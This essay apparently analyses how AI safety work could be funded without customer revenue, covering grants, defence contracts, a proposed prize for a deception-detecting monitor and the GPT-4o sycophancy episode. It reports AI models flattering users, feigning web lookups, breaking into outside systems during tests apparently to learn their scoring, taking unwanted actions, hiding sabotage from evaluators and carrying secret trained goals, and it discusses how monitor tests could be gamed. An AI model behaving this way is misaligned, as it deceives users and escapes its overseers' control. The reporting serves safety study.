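In May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements with Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection to use their AI on classified networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon did not disclose the sums, and some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts. Defence contracts would have to bring in $6.8 billion a year to supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.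 That is 68 times the yearly ceiling of the 2025 award, and nearly a third of what the Pentagon spends on science and technology.

A government client also wants the product to suit its needs. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses lawsuit records to show that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request may be reasonable, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to an army engineer. But refusals are one of the main ways a lab limits what its models will do, and ordinary customers complain about them too. After the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "guardrails are something that are negotiable" with each company, the Los Angeles Times reports.

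Classified work may also teach a lab less about its models than ordinary sales do. The military is a demanding customer, but a lab that depended on it would lack the detailed feedback that customers usually provide. In 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

### Grants for safety research

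The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started with over £15 million and had £27 million (about $37 million) by February 2026. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one in 13 of those that applied, won grants.

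LawZero is among the winners. Its project pairs an AI component that proposes hypotheses with another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Funded work has also begun to appear in papers. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which examines a method of teaching models good behaviour partway through training, credits the project and Coefficient Giving.

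The Alignment Project has a government sponsor but is not fully independent of commercial labs. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. The project may also be an unreliable source of money. The UK Government promised a second round for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the AI Security Institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

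Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has a larger £59 million (about $80 million) programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI act in areas such as power grids only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids.

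ARIA cancelled that competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, had concluded that ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably not select any applicant. When he told colleagues, the chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

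The £18 million went to software that helps AI agents write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds secure software, and a separate team will try to break what they build.

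Results so far are modest. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA funded nine teams to explore practical uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA then dropped the next stage of that work too. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so its main product, the proof-writing software, is still unfinished.

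Stopping the £18 million award was probably a good use of public money, since companies were about to build the same thing anyway. But it sets a discouraging precedent for nonprofit labs. The funder changed its mind about nearly a third of the programme within two years because commercial progress had made the plan out of date, a problem that also applies to much safety research.

*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends permanent institutions for this kind of work. Governments would fund companies that build guardrails for advanced AI, such as secure test environments, automatic shutdown systems and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning. The companies would not be allowed to build frontier models, so they would have no reason to rush one to release. Charters like those of central banks would protect them from interference by ministers.

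However, the proposal would let these companies certify models and block unsafe releases, so they might have to judge whether their own guardrails work. Giving those powers to a separate inspectorate would be safer.

### How the vaccine commitment worked

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 to encourage companies to develop vaccines for diseases of poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the main difficulty as a hold-up problem. A company must pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. Buyers can then insist on a price barely above the cost of making each dose, and a company that expects this will not invest.

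Suppose that development and a factory cost $200 million, each dose costs $2 to make, and 100 million doses would be worth $10 each to the people who receive them. The vaccine is clearly worth having. But if buyers can push the price down to $3, the company loses money unless donors have promised to add something:

| | No commitment | Donors add $1.50 a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives per dose | $3.00 | $4.50 |
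| Left after making 100 million doses | $100m | $250m |
| Minus development and factory | $200m | $200m |
| Profit or loss | –$100m | $50m |

The donors spend $150 million and get a vaccine that would otherwise not exist. They must also make sure the company builds a big enough factory. If they simply pay $1.50 per dose, a sole supplier can build a small factory and still collect the whole $150 million over many years. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promises.

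Five countries and the Gates Foundation made an advance purchase promise for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. They pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the vaccine alliance GAVI launched the scheme two years later. Companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply a share of the 200 million doses needed each year earned the same share of the fund, which GAVI paid as a top-up on the company's first sales. Countries receiving the vaccine had to pay part of the cost and show that they could already deliver another routine vaccine to 70% of children.

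GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine, and annual supply was enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that it had saved 700,000 lives.

It is disputed how many of those lives the commitment saved. Suitable vaccines were already in late trials in 2007, so companies might have supplied them anyway. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. That is encouraging, but it rests on a single comparison between two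 diseases. All three economists had helped design the commitment, and *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review of their paper, recommended further checks on the estimates.

Campaigners also argued that $3.50 was too much. The companies kept supplying the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90, which suggests that at least one of them would have accepted less from the start. Kremer and colleagues reply that underpaying was the bigger danger. They calculated that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price.

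Frontier, a fund for removing carbon dioxide from the air, applied the same idea to a less mature technology. Stripe, Alphabet, Meta, Shopify and McKinsey launched it in 2022 with $925 million to spend by 2030. It pays some young companies in advance for small amounts of removal, and signs larger contracts that pay only on delivery. In one of these larger contracts, signed in 2023, its members agreed to pay the start-up Charm Industrial $53 million for 112,000 tonnes, or about $470 a tonne. The advance payments help companies that could not otherwise survive until delivery. The buyer and seller can also specify the purchase in tonnes of carbon dioxide, even where removal is hard to measure.

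### A promise to buy an AI monitor

A similar promise could pay for a tool that makes frontier models safer. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that paying for results works best when nobody can predict who will succeed and anyone can check the winning solution. Many teams might find a way to detect deception by an AI system, so the first condition holds. The drafted terms below show how a sponsor might try to ensure that anyone can check the solution.

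| Term | Possible commitment |
|---|---|
| Product | A tool that reads a model's internal activity and warns when the model is deceiving users or sabotaging their work |
| Test | Outside teams prepare 100 models and hide a harmful behaviour in 50. The tool must catch at least 45 and wrongly accuse no more than two of the others |
| Judge | A panel run by a government testing institute, whose members hold no AI shares. It uses new models for each attempt and allows two attempts a year |
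| Price | For each frontier lab that uses the tool, the sponsor pays $20 million a year and the lab $2 million, for up to five labs and four years |
| Later supply | The developer keeps offering the tool to labs at $2 million a year |
| Expiry | End of 2031, when unspent money goes to safety grants |

The sponsor would pay at most $400 million. The labs' own contribution would save the sponsor money and help keep it from buying something that passes a technical test but that nobody wants to use. Kremer and colleagues recommend such payments for distant technologies for the second reason. The sponsor should put the $400 million in a trust that holds government bonds, so that developers need not worry that the sponsor will collapse before paying them, as FTX did with its grantees.

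Schmidt Sciences has already planned a contest with a similar test. Some teams create models that deceive, and others must use interpretability tools to find the deception without knowing what to look for.

The main obstacle is that there is no accepted measure of whether a model is safe. Judges can be certain about a hidden behaviour only if someone put it there deliberately. If the outside teams created all 50 deceptive models by the same quick retraining, a developer could build a tool that recognises traces of the retraining instead of deception. The tool would get a perfect score but might miss a model that had learned to deceive during ordinary training. The more money depends on the test, the more effort developers will put into finding such shortcuts.

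Honest developers would also face uncertainty. If a tool catches 45 of 50 deceptive models, its true success rate on models of that kind could plausibly be as low as 78%. A larger test would narrow that range but would not show how the tool performs on kinds of deception the judges had not thought of.

Government testers have the same problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They warned that a dangerous model might still pass, because it could wait to act until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Even the science of measuring what models can do is underdeveloped, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*.

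A sponsor could make cheating harder by hiding behaviours in many ways and by withholding half the payment until the tool passed new tests two years later. It could also let experts judge the result as a whole. Delaney points out that this takes more of the experts' time and rewards people who guess what the judges like. Relying on expert judgement would also weaken the promise, because investors cannot easily predict what a panel will think in 2031.

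Physical devices are easier to specify, because an engineer can check whether a device works, what it costs and how hard it is to remove. Delaney considers equipment that verifies how data centres use their chips the most promising subject for a prize, and suggests committing to buy a set number of devices that restrict a data centre to inference. He is much more pessimistic about writing a technical standard for a solution to alignment. Advance commitments may therefore work better for enforcing limits on AI than for making models trustworthy.

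### Paying for the years before the prize

A commitment removes some of the risk that nobody will buy a successful tool. The developer still needs money to build it, and loses that money if the tool fails. Suppose that a team spends $10 million at the start of each of three years, has a one-in-four chance of passing the test, and relies on investors who want 25% a year. By the end of the third year, its investors need:

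$10 million × (1.25³ + 1.25² + 1.25) = $47.7 million

Because three in four such teams will fail, a successful one must earn four times as much, about $191 million. The drafted commitment would pay the developer $110 million a year for four years if all five labs signed up. Discounted at the same 25% rate, those payments would be worth about $260 million on the day the tool passes. Leaving aside the cost of running the tool, that would justify spending up to about $14 million a year on the attempt, which is about what Anthropic spent on R&D every five hours in early 2026.

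Delaney suggests that waiting could still suit AI donors, who may earn more if they keep their money invested instead of giving grants now. A commenter on his essay objected that waiting helps only if the sponsor expects higher returns than the competitors do. If both could double their money in a year, £2 million next year would be worth no more to a team than £1 million today. The objection is sound for a team that can raise money from investors. A nonprofit team without savings is worse off, because it cannot sell shares in a possible prize.

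Combining grants with a final reward would keep small teams going. A sponsor could pay $5 million to each of ten promising teams, as Frontier does on a smaller scale with its advance purchases, and reserve the rest for a tool that works. Martian, an AI company, has offered $1 million for interpretability research partly on this model, with grants for promising work and awards for finished work. However, the sponsor would again have to choose among applicants, which prizes are meant to avoid.

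A frontier lab could not rely on prizes at any plausible size. To justify a single year of R&D at $23 billion, with the same odds and the same return to investors, a prize paid a year later would have to be worth $115 billion. The programmes and promises described here are tiny by comparison:

| Source of money | Whole sum | Share of one year's R&D at $23bn |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | About $37m | 0.2% |
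| Safeguarded AI | About $80m | 0.3% |
| Drafted commitment for an AI monitor | $400m | 1.7% |
| Four defence awards of July 2025 | Up to $800m | 3.5% |
| Frontier carbon removal | $925m | 4.0% |
| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment | $1.5bn | 6.5% |

Together they would pay for about two months. The same money would last much longer for a safety team that studies other developers' models. The vaccine commitment's $1.5 billion would support 200 researchers for three and a half to six years, excluding compute costs. Under the commitment's rules, however, they would have been paid only after finishing the work.

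## What labs learn from paying users: the GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Grants, contracts and prizes would not replace what a lab learns from its users. The leading labs say they need this information to make their models safe, because people who use a model for real work find faults its makers missed, and some users abuse it in ways nobody predicted.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, which would leave developers little to do beforehand except treat weak systems with great caution. The company now expects steady progress and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

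OpenAI's early experience supports this. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the first two years of outside developers' access to GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for dangers its research had predicted, such as political disinformation. It caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model, many for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles, but a trial with longer texts showed that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking.

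Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Dario Amodei argues that safety helps sales because businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). OpenAI had seen signs of this by 2022. It trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions as part of its safety research, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original.

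Some founders of AI safety start-ups go further and treat revenue as a test of whether safety work is useful. A company with a useless product soon loses its customers, while a grant-funded team can spend years on a problem that interests only its funders. But customers pay for what helps them, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that a user's interests can conflict with society's. Revenue also gives the most weight to what the biggest spenders want.

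Most of these arguments support letting people use a model, which a lab can do without charging them. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it had nothing to sell. It published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. The company has since presented GPT-2 as an example of its older, more cautious approach. Miles Brundage, the first-listed author of the 2022 article, accused it of rewriting its history, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*. He has a point, because releasing a model in stages and learning from each stage is iterative deployment.

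Anthropic's original case for building frontier models depended even less on users. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), most of the company's evidence about AI came from training and evaluating models. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

### What went wrong in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It praised almost any idea and supported some people's delusions, VentureBeat (2025) reported. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, the model gave it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

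OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour by having it answer many prompts, scoring the answers, and training it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

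An invented example shows how a small change in the scoring can do this. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives them 5 and 9:

| Weight on users' approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Frankness |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattery |

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. One was an A/B test, in which the company gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

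| Check before launch | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not track sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it "slightly off", but none flagged sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and habits | Users seemed to like it |

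OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the model, but users approved of it, and OpenAI went with the users. The company's own written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had co-written the 2022 article, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

The company reacted quickly once the model was in wide use, and the whole episode lasted about five days. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

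OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future launches over personality or honesty problems, even when the statistics looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and give more weight to its expert testers. It also said it had learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

The episode therefore only partly supports the labs' argument. Within days, public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed. But users' approval had probably helped cause the fault, and then helped the model pass its last test. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A lab without users would have had no thumbs-up data to train on, but it could still have produced a sycophantic model, because people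 hired to rate answers also tend to prefer agreeable ones.

OpenAI did not need a vast audience to find the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but a handful of testers sensed something wrong before any of those users saw the update. A test for sycophancy, or managers more willing to trust their testers, could have stopped the release. OpenAI could have learned only from users how many of them relied on ChatGPT for personal advice, and that reliance made the flattery much more dangerous.

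OpenAI's account does not show that it launched the update to make money. But a company whose revenue depends on its product's popularity has an extra reason to believe good ratings. Legal experts worry about the same pressure at Anthropic now that it has a share price to protect, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### What else wide use has revealed

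Labs with millions of users can also find patterns that no single conversation would show. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to look for them without its staff reading people's messages. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, Claude describes each group, and the tool discards groups that contain too few people.

Anthropic described the results in December 2024, after running Clio on a million conversations. The most common use was building websites and apps, at about 10%. To check the method, its researchers invented almost 20,000 conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio identified the topics correctly 94% of the time. Clio also found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, but the same pattern appeared across many accounts. Clio also showed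 that Anthropic's older filters had wrongly flagged some job seekers' CVs.

The labs' misuse reports are more alarming. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. According to OpenAI, it and Microsoft had earlier jointly disclosed misuse by state-backed groups. These reports cover only the abusers the labs caught, and outsiders cannot check most of the details.

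A large user base matters most for studying rare problems. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 560,000 people. A trial with 20,000 users would include about 14 such people, too few to learn much about how a model should respond to them.

Records of real use can also improve a lab's pre-launch tests. In December 2025 OpenAI's researchers described taking old conversations, removing identifying details and having a newer model write the next reply. With this method they found GPT-5.1 using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour because their questions differ from what people ask, and because a model may detect that it is being tested.

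### The failures of 2026

The most serious failures of 2026 happened during tests, not customers' use. In July, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's prospectus cites the year's cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can happen when AI acts on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

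More customers would not have prevented either incident. Thumbs-up ratings and sales figures don't show whether a model will leave its test environment, and a lab that waited for users to report such behaviour would learn of it too late. A grant-funded lab would run similar tests, so it would face the same dangers and could learn the same lessons.

OpenAI has also found serious faults by letting only its own staff use a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that checks the whole course of the model's work instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards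 caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor.

OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it is, but the model had no customers. Staff are a narrow group who mostly do technical work, so their use could not have shown how the model would treat a lonely teenager or what a fraudster would do with it.

Labs learn most from user data about how people behave, including what they ask for, what they come to rely on and how they try to cheat. They learn much less about a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, because the people it deceives will not complain. Researchers study that danger by creating it on purpose. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes one such experiment, which needed an advanced model but no users. In 2023 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was training a version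 of Claude to pursue a secret goal, to see whether standard methods could remove it.

Customers give AI agents long and varied tasks that a lab might not think to test. OpenAI found that tests based on real incidents made the model safer in later use. A lab that used its agents only for its own research could miss failures that occur in a hospital's or bank's computer systems.

### Numbers, variety, attackers and payment

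Paying customers give a lab several things, and a funder would need to replace only those that matter for safety. One is a large number of conversations. If each conversation has an independent 1-in-*N* chance of producing a particular failure, a lab needs about 3 × *N* conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table compares three sources of conversations: a trial with 20,000 civil servants, each holding five conversations a week; WildChat, a research project that collected a million conversations in about 13 months; and ChatGPT in April 2025, assuming only one conversation a week for each user.

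| Failure rate | Conversations needed | Civil service trial | WildChat | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 hours | About a day | 4 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 weeks | 4 months | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 6 years | 32 years | 10 hours |

A modest trial is therefore enough to reveal common faults like GPT-4o's flattery, but developers can find the rarest faults in time to act only if the service has a very large number of users. Even then, someone has to recognise the fault, and OpenAI's A/B test shows that users can like a model's faulty behaviour.

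The variety of users can matter more than their number. Twenty thousand civil servants would mostly write reports and summarise documents, so a million of their conversations might never include a child, a medical emergency or a fraud. Ordinary users also cannot stand in for attackers, who target models that are capable and easy to reach. The most determined attackers have money or secrets to gain.

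Labs learn the least from payment itself. Most of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 paid nothing, and their complaints were just as useful. Payment does show that people value the service. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in a year, and that the same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is good evidence that Claude is useful, but a sycophantic model might have kept its customers too. Billing details also help a lab identify abusers, although labs can require proof of identity for free accounts.

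Paying customers can limit what a lab learns, because a business that sends confidential work through a model has good reason to want the records deleted. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's difficult third quarter partly to data retention issues with Claude Fable. A free service could require users to let it study their conversations.

### Substitutes for customers

The closest substitute is a free public service. At early 2026 rates, free use of Claude cost Anthropic at most about $1.3 billion a year, which would add less than 6% to an R&D bill of $23 billion. Also giving away everything that Anthropic's paying customers used would cost another $4.8 billion a year, for a total of about $6 billion, or roughly a quarter of the R&D bill. Demand would also grow if the service were free, so the lab would have to ration access.

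A lab without sales that offered a free service would still face some of the pressure it hoped to avoid. Its managers might chase popularity, particularly if their funders judged them by the number of users. But they could release a model late or make it less agreeable without losing income, and they would have less reason to train it on users' approval.

WildChat shows that a research group can collect real user conversations with much less money. Researchers at Ai2 and several universities offered people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected a million conversations in 68 languages from more than 200,000 IP addresses. Automatic filters rated about a tenth of the users' messages as toxic. Any lab can run these messages through its own model and examine the replies. However, the users found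 the service on Hugging Face, which mostly attracts technical people, and they knew that others would read what they wrote. The collection also ages quickly, since few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to run software for hours.

Access to another lab's records would solve the problem of outdated data. To protect users' privacy, outside researchers could submit questions and receive only totals from a tool like Clio. But the records would show only how people use that lab's model, so researchers would learn which scams are spreading but not whether a different model would help with them.

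In government trials, people use AI for real work, but the organisers usually measure something other than its mistakes. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant for three months, and reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day by their own estimates. A similar trial could record errors and bad advice as carefully as time saved. Including hospitals, schools and courts would add some of the variety that a trial of office workers lacks.

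Labs can get people to imitate attackers for little money. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past a new safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people held over 300,000 conversations. Four of them passed every level, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The challenge told Anthropic more about that safeguard than ordinary customers could have, because nearly everyone taking part was trying to break it. But Anthropic chose the target, and paid teams look for the weaknesses they are asked to find. They may not think of the new uses that criminals invent, which OpenAI encountered with GPT-3.

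### The loss for each kind of lab

A lab that matched the leaders would lose the most by giving up paying customers, because it would often be the first to release a model with new abilities, and no other company's users could have found the problems already. A free service could recover most of the information about everyday use for $1.3 billion a year, a small part of the budget. What Anthropic learns from businesses would be harder to replace, because a company is unlikely to rebuild its work around a free model that a donor or minister might stop funding. The lab would therefore probably find out later how its agents fail during long, complicated jobs.

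A follower lab needs to gather less information itself, because by the time it releases a model, people have used similar ones for months and other labs may have published the worst failures. A service the size of WildChat, regular public challenges and one or two government trials might cost it tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with at least $2.4 billion for research compute. It would still need these checks, because one change in training can spoil an otherwise familiar model, as the GPT-4o update did.

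A team that studies other developers' models has no product, so having no customers doesn't directly harm it. But it needs to know how people use those models, and only the companies that run them have up-to-date records. If every frontier lab stopped serving the public, the team would lose its best source of evidence about misuse. As long as some labs keep selling, its main problem is getting them to share their records.
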